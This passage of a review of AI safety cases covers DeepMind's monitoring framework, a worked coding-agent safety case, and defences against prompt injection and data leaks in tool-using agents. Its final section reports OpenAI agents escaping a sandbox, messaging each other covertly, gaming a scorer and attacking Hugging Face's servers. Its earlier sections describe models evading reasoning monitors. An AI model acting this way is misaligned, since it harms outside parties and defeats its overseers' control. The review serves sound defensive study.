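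It is harder to say how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. Robin Bloomfield, one of its two originators, helped design the review, so the paper partly demonstrates a method in which he has a stake. The reviewers report that many problems were obvious on the first reading, at least once they had pooled their notes, and that experience mattered a great deal. But they had studied the method the week before. The search for counter-examples and the close reading of the cited works came later and produced some of the strongest objections.

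### DeepMind's framework since then

Phuong explained the intended top-level claim to the reviewers before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. The company has also changed its policy. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers several of the same points as the review, but it came out ten days before the review's date, so it cannot be a reply to the published text.

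The framework defines internal deployment as release to Google employees for internal use, so "internal" can mean the whole company. It also has a category for high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to build security systems or to automate AI research. After each round of post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour), DeepMind checks whether the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This is a better trigger for reopening a safety case than a fixed four-month period. The framework still gives no figure for severe harm.

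The biggest change is to when DeepMind has to write a safety case. Before version 3.1, a model with enough stealth and awareness to threaten human control reached a "critical capability level" under the framework, though in version 3.0, from September 2025, DeepMind described the levels for misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 keeps almost the same description but makes it a "tracked capability level", a new and lower category for significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches this level, DeepMind periodically assesses its residual risk and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

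Google DeepMind now requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level. In AI research, that means the model has substantially accelerated AI progress or can do the work of a whole research team at similar cost. A new model could therefore have the stealth and awareness that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked, according to the 2025 case, without DeepMind's framework requiring a safety case for it. The required risk assessment might address the same questions, but the framework does not require it to be an argument that others can check.

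When the framework requires a safety case, the "appropriate governance function" within the company decides whether to accept it. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework's thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

DeepMind has shifted its effort towards watching what its agents do. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their safety team at DeepMind reused the stealth and awareness tests for Gemini 3 Pro. The team now also uses them to check whether a model can evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. The team is preparing to rely on control in case that reasoning stops being readable, and has worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into agents used inside the company.

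DeepMind's plan for controlling its AI agents, published in June 2026, treats them as possible insider threats. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* describes four levels of detection and three of response, which DeepMind ties to how capable the models become. Reversible actions can proceed and be checked later in the logs, while the most dangerous ones need a system that blocks them in time. DeepMind measures how much of the agents' activity it monitors, how much misconduct it catches and how fast it responds. These measurements could supply much of the evidence about oversight that the 2025 case lacked.

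The first results also suggest that scheming is a small part of the problem. DeepMind's monitors had analysed about a million coding tasks, and most of what they flagged came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to fulfil it, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). An agent can delete data by mistake without stealth or a hidden aim, so a safety case limited to scheming would miss that risk.

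For its newest model, DeepMind published a separate safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its chapter on loss of control includes the capability assessments, a wider risk assessment with a stated scope and key assumptions, and tests of the model's alignment. In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts 217 pages and complains that some scores are impossible to interpret. He also reports that the model is much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, and can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. These abilities would make it hard for DeepMind to reuse the argument it made for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

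## A worked safety case for a coding agent in a robotics company

A company that buys a model has to justify using it in its own setting. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through this problem for RobotCorp, an invented firm whose robots share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write product code faster and more cheaply. The firm already has a safety case for code written by people, so its safety team only has to address what the agent changes.

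Over 12 weeks in 2026, team members played the experts who write the case and the manager who has to act on it. No agent wrote any code, and the team listed nearly all the evidence for the safeguards as still "to be gathered". The trial is therefore useful for seeing what a customer's safety case would have to contain, but not for judging whether one would succeed.

### Why DeepMind's safety case could not be reused

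The team first tried to use DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a ready-made part of RobotCorp's case. But that argument covered use inside Google and relied on DeepMind's oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model.

The two cases also used different harm thresholds. RobotCorp wanted to avoid any loss above $10 million, any death, and any harm with more than one casualty. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* assumed a threshold of $1 billion or more than 100 deaths for DeepMind's case. A robot killing one technician would fall far below that threshold. DeepMind's case also had serious defeaters that the RobotCorp team found no way to resolve.

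The team still kept the inability argument as one part of its case, to add confidence. Of the 18 defeaters in its table, 11 target that argument, and the team expects to remove the argument from any future version.

### A narrower use and a different decision

RobotCorp originally planned to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use across the company, but the team could not make a safety case for that, so it limited the agent to writing code for the product development team. The engineers who build RobotCorp's safety systems could not use the agent, because an agent that helped write the checks on its own work might weaken them.

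The team also widened the system's boundary, because RobotCorp cannot prove much about a model that another company trained but can build and test what surrounds it. The system includes the agent's software and permissions, the monitoring of its code, the firm's IT security controls and the physical protections on the robots. Gemini 2.5 as Google supplies it is outside the boundary, and RobotCorp's claim is about its own configured version.

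Finally, the team changed the decision from whether to deploy to whether to pay for building the safeguards and gathering the evidence. The head of product development would make this decision, and RobotCorp would decide about deployment later. This makes sense because nobody can test a safeguard that does not exist, and the firm can stop the work if it goes badly. It also makes the safety case much easier to write, since the case only has to show that a convincing argument for deployment might be possible. The team did not compare the cost of the safeguards with the expected gain in productivity, which a manager would need to decide on funding. One member worried that RobotCorp might keep postponing the deployment decision in this way and eventually have to make it without good evidence.

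### One chance in 10,000

The top-level claim is that the agent, including any updates to it, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. By the 3/*n* rule, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 three-month deployments (7,500 years of use) without such harm to support this claim by testing alone. Even with that many deployments, the full results would not be known after three months, because the team counts harm over the whole lifetime of the robots that contain the agent's code.

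The team did not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything and lists this as an open defeater. The figure may be tolerable for one firm, but if 10,000 firms each only just met it, together they would cause about one unacceptable harm every three months.

The team divided the allowed probability between three sources of harm:

| Source of harm | Allowed probability | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
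| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Detailed for product code, in outline for the firm's other systems |

The trial therefore covers only a quarter of the allowed probability. Mistakes may well matter more than scheming in practice, since most of what DeepMind's monitors flagged in its own coding agents came from misunderstanding or eagerness. The numbers for scheming are also still inconsistent, because the team gave product code the full 1 in 40,000 and left nothing for harm that the agent might cause in other ways, such as through the firm's finance system.

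### Checks on the code and limits on the robots

The team assumed that the agent was misaligned and asked whether the safeguards would stop it. The team had initially inherited DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on employees, but withdrew it because nobody had quantified it and no measurement could disprove it. Instead, the team proposed to measure a catch rate, the share of harmful changes planted by testers that the checks stop before anyone merges them into the product's code. The checks must work against an agent that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the review process, but cannot alter the checking tools or their records.

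Every change must match an approved requirement, much as in aircraft software. Several automated tools then examine the agent's changes, individually and together. Two engineers review any change that affects safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and removes the agent's work since the last verified version from every build until someone has rechecked that work.

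The robots have their own protections, such as physical limits that no code can override and a safety monitor that does not depend on the software. These work whether a flaw in the code is deliberate or accidental.

Barrett and colleagues set no target for the catch rate, but an example shows how the safeguards could make the claim testable. Suppose the agent attempts one harmful change in three months and the code checks miss 1 in 100 such changes. To stay within 1 in 40,000, the physical protections could then fail in at most 1 in 400 of the cases that reach them. By the 3/*n* rule, RobotCorp could support the 1 in 100 figure with 300 planted changes, all caught, and the 1 in 400 figure with 1,200 trials of the physical protections without a failure. It would need about 1,500 tests in total, compared with about 120,000 deployments to support the 1 in 40,000 figure from deployments alone.

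The saving depends on two strong assumptions: that the planted changes resemble what a scheming agent would try, and that the physical protections are not weak against the same changes that get past the code checks. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did not meet a condition similar to the second. More attempts would also raise the risk, so ten harmful changes in three months would require protections about ten times as good.

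The team left some weaknesses unresolved. The code checks might all miss the same flaws, and the analysis of all the agent's changes together has no established precedent for comparison. Suspending the agent also would not affect code already in customers' robots, so RobotCorp would have to audit that code and perhaps recall the robots.

The agent might also affect the safety case, since it writes tests that RobotCorp could use as evidence. The team's rule is that nothing the agent writes counts as evidence until someone establishes the same point independently. A policy also prohibits the agent from working on the safety case, but so far no technical barrier prevents it from doing so.

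The team found further gaps in its list of hazards when it compared its work with guidance on insider threats from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, even though the agent had only one job in one company. The team had not considered that the agent might influence employees, and had paid little attention to leaks of commercial secrets.

### Revalidation after a change

RobotCorp defines the agent's configuration as the model version, the software that runs the model and the agent's permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code changes but can't merge them until RobotCorp has repeated its tests. The three-month claim therefore doesn't assume that the model stays the same.

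The rule could create a lot of work, because the model's developer may decide when the model changes. If RobotCorp repeated every test in the example above that involves the agent's code, it would have to plant 300 new changes for each update. RobotCorp could reduce this work by skipping some updates, provided that the developer kept the old version available.

An agent with a memory may become more capable as it learns about the code and the reviewers. The rule would not trigger new tests in this case, because the agent's configuration stays the same. RobotCorp could deal with this by also repeating the tests at fixed intervals, or by clearing the agent's memory.

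### Testing the person who signs

The trial mainly tested a way to check that decision-makers understand the safety cases they accept. Barrett and colleagues worry that tight deadlines and AI-written documents will produce cases that look coherent but nobody really understands. The problem is older than AI, as hardly anyone at the Nimrod's base knew its safety case existed.

They propose that the decision-maker write a statement, structured like a small safety case, claiming to understand enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system, the decision, and the reasons for choosing it over the alternatives. The decision-maker must then back up the statement in tests. In one test, they explain the argument from memory to a colleague, who must be able to restate it afterwards. In another, they look for errors that an expert has planted in the safety case. Before seeing the expert's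 answer, they also write down which claims would weaken if, for example, a safeguard turned out to be unreliable.

The statement also records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. A manager does not need to know how Gemini works inside. But if the decision depends on something the manager does not understand, they must learn it, give a reason for trusting someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. In one of the trial's records, the decision depended on two things that the person playing the decision-maker did not understand at all: where the 1 in 10,000 figure came from and the consequences of declining or delaying.

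The team devised these tests but did not run them. The decision-maker or the project group would mark some of them, and both may want the project to go ahead. The tests that use planted errors and written predictions are more convincing because the decision-maker can clearly fail them. A decision-maker who passes may still approve a bad safety case, since the expert can plant only errors they know about.

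### How other industries sell parts

RobotCorp had to design its safeguards with less help from the model's developer than buyers of other safety-related parts usually get. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, a compliant part must come with a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that this is because a buyer who knows the machine doesn't know the inside of a sensor, while the sensor's maker knows how and how often it fails but not which machine it will protect or who will maintain it. A software maker also cannot consider every possible use, so it has to list the assumptions behind its design and describe the safe state that the software returns to after certain failures.

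Car makers buy some parts, such as microcontrollers, that suppliers develop without knowing which car will use them. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes some safety requirements and lists "assumptions of use" for the buyer to meet. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, tells buyers to check that the assumed requirements match their own and that the assumptions hold. If either check fails, buyers must add safeguards or use another part. The chip maker Microchip, for instance, requires customers to fulfil every assumption of use in its manual.

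Railway signalling has a similar system under EN 50129. The new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), covers both generic products and systems for specific uses. Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR) accepts a generic product's safety case only as support for a case about the particular project. Under CRR's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, the project's case must show that each condition attached to the product has been met or carried forward into the case's own conditions.

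Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply a component safety case of this kind with each model. It would state the conditions under which the developer's claims hold, what the customer has to do, and the known ways in which the model can fail or be attacked. It would also give test results for an identified configuration, which customers could use to decide how capable an adversary their safeguards must withstand. Developers do not currently provide such cases. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers' use of safety cases in general as limited and inconsistent, and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

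### Conditions of use without a fixed function

A safety manual normally starts by describing what the part does. Flexible parts need more detailed manuals, according to the 61508 Association, and a general-purpose model is about as flexible as a part can be. A developer could not easily rely on the model's record with earlier customers instead, because IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for parts with restricted and specified functions.

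Unused functions are another problem. Under ISO 26262, a buyer can accept a part with unneeded functions if the buyer can ensure they stay off. For ordinary software, ZVEI suggests checking that the application never calls them. RobotCorp cannot switch off everything Gemini has learned that is irrelevant to robots. It can withhold tools and passwords, which limits where the agent can act but not what it writes in the code it is allowed to change.

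A developer could still write useful conditions about the model's configuration and surroundings. It might say that its test results apply only to a particular version with particular tools, and only if the agent cannot alter the systems that check its work. RobotCorp could verify this from its permission settings without predicting what the agent will do. Makers of configurable industrial controllers already have to state which combinations of components suit which level of safety.

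Failure rates are harder to pass on, because a model that rarely exceeds its permissions in the developer's tests may do so more often with RobotCorp's instructions and code. The developer's figures would help RobotCorp design its own tests but could not replace them. A developer might also set conditions that few customers could meet, such as expert review of every line of code, and then blame the customer for any accident. Somebody independent should therefore check that the conditions are practical.

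For ordinary coding errors, RobotCorp may not need a component safety case. ISO 26262 already has rules for software tools, including code generators. In ZVEI's example, a code generator needs no special qualification if the buyer fully verifies its output with tests, reviews and automated analysis. Such verification suits an agent that makes unintentional mistakes, but it offers less protection against an agent that looks for errors the checks will miss, and none against one that uses its access to move the firm's money.

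Conditions of use are most promising for a buyer like RobotCorp, which has already narrowed the agent's job and can enforce limits on its permissions. They are much weaker when a developer offers an agent that can run code directly to the public, because most users have no safety team to check the conditions or build the missing safeguards. In that case, the developer has to build those safeguards into the product.

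## A calendar agent limited by rules on its tools

RobotCorp can limit what its coding agent may access, but it first has to work out which limits to set. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out such limits for a much simpler agent, which resolves clashes in a person's calendar. It has three tools: one lists events, one changes an event and one sends email.

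In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day. The agent finds that it clashes with a work meeting and offers to move the meeting to 3 pm. The user agrees. The agent then tells colleagues about the change in an email that reveals details of the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, every tool worked as described, and the user had approved the move.

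### From losses to rules

Doshi and colleagues look for such hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use for aircraft and automated vehicles. STPA looks for unsafe interactions between parts, which can arise even when every part is working, whereas the fault-tree analysis of the train door looked for combinations of failed parts. In the standard version, described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), analysts model the system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which sends control actions to the process below it and receives feedback. They list the control actions that would be unsafe, work out how each could happen, and turn each hazard into a constraint.

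The adapted version starts with the people affected. The user values privacy, so one possible loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely news, so another is hearing about a change too late. The developers then ask which behaviours could cause each loss, and which losses are serious enough to address. The resulting requirements are that notification emails must contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more, and that the agent must promptly tell all other attendees when it changes an event.

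A model might follow these requirements, but nobody could verify that it always would, because "essential" is a matter of judgement. Doshi and colleagues therefore restate them as rules that ordinary software can check:

- Event details are private to people who are not attending the event, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
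- Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

The first rule is an example of information flow control, in which software labels data, copies the labels to anything derived from it, and blocks any flow the labels forbid. The second rule governs the order in which tools run.

The two rules do not cover everything that could go wrong. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, but an agent could move a board meeting to Sunday night and tell everyone at once without breaking either rule. STPA makes the search for hazards systematic but cannot prove that the search is complete. It also takes a lot of skilled labour, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies as the main constraint on its use.

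### Enforcing the rules outside the model

The plan is for separate software to intercept every tool call before it runs, so the agent cannot skip the check. The software would block private data from entering an email and require a notification after each change. It would allow the first notification to each attendee without asking the user, but would require the user to confirm any email that includes private information.

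The model reads the whole calendar before it writes the email, so anything in the calendar may influence the text. The sentence "I have to see a doctor at noon" can reveal the appointment without repeating any words from the calendar entry. If the software treats everything the model writes after reading the appointment as private, it has to block every notification, and the agent can no longer satisfy the second rule.

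Doshi and colleagues suggest several ways around this. The software could hide unrelated events before the model writes the email, allow only approved templates, or ask for confirmation only when an email goes outside the company. Hiding events looks the most reliable for this leak, because the model needs only the fact that noon is taken, not the reason.

The software also needs labels that show which data is private and what each tool can do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that connects agents to tools, has only minimal, optional ones. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to come with labels for its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is verified. A label could also be "unsure", which would trigger a question to the user.

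A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but a third-party tool may have undisclosed effects. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file, as described, but also reports the file's size to a metrics service. The paper proposes analysing a tool's code automatically to find such effects, and having the developer wrap each one in a small sandbox that checks details such as the file path when the tool runs. This requires the developer's cooperation and, if the tool runs on a remote server, some proof that the server is running the analysed code.

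### What the formal check showed

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Their model represents the tools, the messages, the labels and the steps of a run. It defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that is not authorised to receive it. Alloy's analyser then tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length.

The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules but found none with them. It still found useful sequences under the rules, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants. The rules can therefore prevent leaks without making the agent useless, at least in the model.

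This analysis checked only the rules. It involved no language model, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept the calls. The analyser would have missed any leak that needed more steps than it tried. The analysis also assumes that the labels are correct, so if the calendar marked the medical appointment as public, the original leak would recur without breaking a rule. A safety case would need separate evidence that the labels are correct and that no call can bypass the intercepting software.

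Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built a similar working system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. It labels private records by source and checks every attempt to write or share something. In tests where outsiders tried to extract private information through ordinary requests, at most 3.3% of the private items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best rival defence. But the system still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed text reveals a private record in paraphrase, so this step has no firm guarantee.

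### Safe tools in unsafe combinations

Adam and colleagues at Brown University describe a leak that takes only two ordinary tool calls. A user asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, which works like a password for an online service. One tool copies the file, another publishes the project, and the key becomes public. The researchers saw this happen with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku.

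Copying the file is harmless while it stays on the user's machine, and publishing a project is harmless if it contains no secrets, so a reviewer who looked at either call alone would have no reason to stop it. Cutting off the network would prevent the leak, but it would also block the publishing the user asked for, and Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off such a restriction quickly.

Nobody can review every combination of tools in advance. One set of shopping tasks used to test agents has 39 tools, which gives 1,521 ordered pairs and 59,319 sequences of three. Information flow control avoids this problem because the developer labels each tool and data source once, and the software tracks the data through any sequence. It would have stopped the key from leaking if a person or program had labelled the file as secret.

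The software also has to keep track of earlier steps. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, tested a monitor on 95 sessions that became unsafe over several turns. It caught none of them when it checked each turn separately, and all 95 when it kept a record of the session, with no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. The researchers wrote these sessions themselves, so the monitor would probably do worse on real ones.

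### Separating instructions from data

An attacker can deliberately cause the same combinations. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can include text for the calendar agent to read, such as an instruction to email the week's events to an outside address. The model receives the invitation and the user's request in the same stream of text, and may obey both. Filters that look for suspicious text help, but an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until it gets through.

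CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the user's request from outside content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A planning model sees the request but no outside content, and it writes the whole plan as a program before the agent reads any outside content. A second, quarantined model reads that content and returns only values the program requests, such as a date. Ordinary software runs the program, so an invitation cannot add a step to it.

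Outside content can still change the values the program uses. If the program emails whoever organised the meeting, an attacker may be able to supply the address. CaMeL deals with this through additional rules on where data may go. Those rules would also matter for the medical appointment, because even without an attacker's influence, the planner could write a program that puts the reason for the change in the email.

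The other drawback is that the planner has to foresee everything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, compared CaMeL with their own defence on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Both give an agent everyday tasks in simulated applications, plant malicious instructions in what it reads, and count completed tasks and successful attacks. AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended. In one, the agent has to fetch a verification code from an email before it can pay for a purchase. These are the results with the model GPT-5.6-luna, using the most successful group of attacks on each benchmark:

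| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.8% | 19.5% | 74.8% |
| CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% | 0% | 73.6% |

CaMeL's perfect security score on AgentDyn means little because the agent completed none of the tasks. It probably failed because the next step in these tasks often depends on text that the planner is not allowed to see. Li and colleagues have an interest in CaMeL doing badly, but *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), a separate comparison, also found that it completed few AgentDyn tasks. CaMeL's security on AgentDojo varied greatly with the model. With a Qwen model, only 0.3% of attacks succeeded.

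Foerster and colleagues adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner writes branches for many situations in advance, averaging about 40 per plan, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agent retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but they could use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into a branch that the planner had written for real notices.

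A simpler defence is to take tools away when the agent first reads something untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a machine-checked proof that this works for agents that follow a plan fixed in advance. If the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, injections can reveal only what the plan could already have revealed. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one call and that no call bypasses the monitor. It does not cover agents whose model chooses every step as it goes.

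This defence would make the calendar agent less useful. Dongol counts a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations as untrusted, so the agent would lose its email tool as soon as it listed the events and could no longer notify anyone.

Asking the user to approve emails would keep the tool available, but each approval has to cover the exact message. Dongol describes an agent that may send one email, whatever it contains, after the user approves a reply. An injected instruction causes the agent to send private data under that approval, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted to send.

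### Guarantees and their cost in completed tasks

PACE lets the model choose each step and checks every call just before it runs. One check traces whether secret or untrusted data could reach a dangerous effect. The other compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised. Li and colleagues prove that, if both checks pass and their conditions hold, the effects are authorised and no recorded path connects secret or untrusted data to a dangerous effect. The proof covers only the data flows and effects that the tools declare, so it does not cover a secret that the model has paraphrased or a side effect that a tool does not declare.

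The proof also applies to a stricter version of PACE than the one in the table. The tested version allows a call that the first check blocked if the second check approves it. Most of its usefulness seems to depend on this exception. In a smaller comparison, an agent with only the first check completed 14% of AgentDojo tasks and none of the AgentDyn tasks. The stricter version cannot override the first check, so it would probably complete few tasks too.

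On the full benchmarks, the tested version reduced task completion by at most three percentage points, but in the smaller comparison it halved completion on AgentDyn, from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues also ran attacks that adapted to the defence, which succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none of 30 with it. By the 3/*n* rule, zero successes in 30 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

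NEXUS, the monitor from the multi-turn test, applies nine fixed rules to a plan, searches the details of each call for passwords and sensitive locations, and calculates a risk score. It then allows the plan, blocks it, sends it back for revision or asks the user. Checking a plan takes about a fifth of a millisecond, but NEXUS offers no formal guarantee.

Hossain and colleagues also wrote 200 plans designed to be hard for the rules. NEXUS allowed 19 of the 35 safe plans, blocked three and asked the user about the other 13. It blocked 30 of the 71 plans it should have blocked, asked about 35 and allowed six. Much of the protection would therefore depend on the user's answers. Both Doshi and colleagues and Adam and colleagues warn that people stop paying attention when software asks too often. The tests scored decisions about plans, so they do not show how many tasks an agent would complete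 under NEXUS.

The monitor also cannot detect intent. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same tools, only about half of the plans the monitor flagged were harmful.

Blocking a bad call reduces task completion less if the agent can recover. Summers and colleagues use software to check where the data in each call came from. For example, a product the user wants to reorder must come from the user's order history. When the software ended the task at the first violation, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell by 36 percentage points. When the agent instead received an explanation of which rule the call had broken and where to find acceptable data, the share was 6.5 points higher than with no defence. With a Qwen model, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded.

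These success rates are weaker evidence than they look. *AgentDyn* (2026) calls its own attacks relatively weak against the newest models, because research on attacks lags well behind the development of defences. Its main aim was to test whether agents remain useful with a defence in place. Summers and colleagues add that current benchmarks rarely examine what happens inside a tool or follow data through a long series of steps.

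### Can permissions contain any agent?

Doshi and colleagues limit themselves to agents with one task. They argue that an agent with a wide scope is hard to secure because nobody can state precisely what safe behaviour would be. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, is more optimistic in *Agent Safety is a Box*. Brooker argues that developers can run an agent in an isolated environment with a single exit, and enforce exact rules at that exit on which tools the agent may use and how, without needing to predict or constrain what it thinks.

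Brooker gives the example of a rule that limits each order to one refund, no larger than the purchase price. The rule holds whatever the agent reads, so a prompt injection cannot produce a larger refund. This addresses the problem of bounded function, because the developer can limit the outcome without listing the agent's possible actions. But the rule may still allow large losses. A shop with 10,000 orders averaging $50 could lose $500,000 if the agent refunded every order.

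Fixed permissions work less well when the same action can be right or wrong depending on the context. The calendar agent needs to email colleagues and the coding agent needs to publish, so a list of permitted tools can't block leaks through these tools without also blocking their good uses.

The problem is greatest for agents that can run any command. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, placed a policy gate between such an agent and the operating system. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the gate also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. Any such arrangement also depends on isolation, which failed in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

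A compromise is to write new rules for each request. PACE derives permissions from the user's request, and Summers and colleagues have a language model draft rules for each task. A general-purpose agent then becomes task-specific for the duration of the request. This is the most promising answer to the objection from Doshi and colleagues, but it makes writing the rules the hard part. Summers and colleagues checked theirs by hand, which nobody could do for millions of users, and some rules were still so strict that they blocked safe actions. A request such as "sort out my inbox" also contains very little from which to derive rules.

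### One layer of enforcement or three

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of enforcement can be enough, however well it is built, because the information needed to judge safety arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Before the robot sets off, software can check that the plan matches the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. The software can find out only later that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can react to a resident who steps into the corridor only while the robot is moving.

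The argument is convincing for a robot but weaker for the calendar agent, which has no moving parts and so has little use for the third layer. The calendar agent does need checks at more than one time, since an attendee may join or leave a meeting after the agent makes its plan but before it sends the email. However, a single gateway that checks every call could perform all of these checks, using new information as it arrives.

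Each of the three layers here guards against a different danger, so the system fails if any one of them does. RobotCorp's code checks and physical protections instead back each other up, so harm requires both to fail. Adding layers therefore does not necessarily multiply the protection. In the worst case, the three layers' failure probabilities add up. If the layers are equally reliable but the relationship between their failures is unknown, each must fail no more than once in 30,000 uses to guarantee RobotCorp's target of 1 in 10,000.

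By the 3/*n* rule, that would take about 90,000 failure-free trials of each layer. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the usual statistics do not apply directly, because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. They also say that developers would have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever the model changed.

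## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the safety cases that followed

Every rule about an agent's tools depends on how well the agent is isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox when hundreds of agents got out and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI has since written guidelines for safety cases that apply during training, long before release.

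### A test without the usual safeguards

ExploitGym is a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

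OpenAI tested the agents without several protections that customers' agents have. It had removed the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also lacked the standard instructions about staying within bounds and the second model that reviews risky tool calls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already used monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but did not run them on these tests.

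There was a good reason to remove the classifiers, because a thorough test has to bring out a model's full abilities, as in Goemans and colleagues' template, and so uses the model in its most dangerous form. That reason does not apply to the monitors, which could have watched the agents without lowering their scores. Without them, the safety of the test depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

### What the agents reached

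The agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages and had its own internet connection. They also used this service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had earlier argued for risk reports over safety cases, investigated the agents' behaviour with two researchers from METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

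Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had found the flag. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

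OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents carried out the attack to improve their test score.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and used a stolen login to store files in somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

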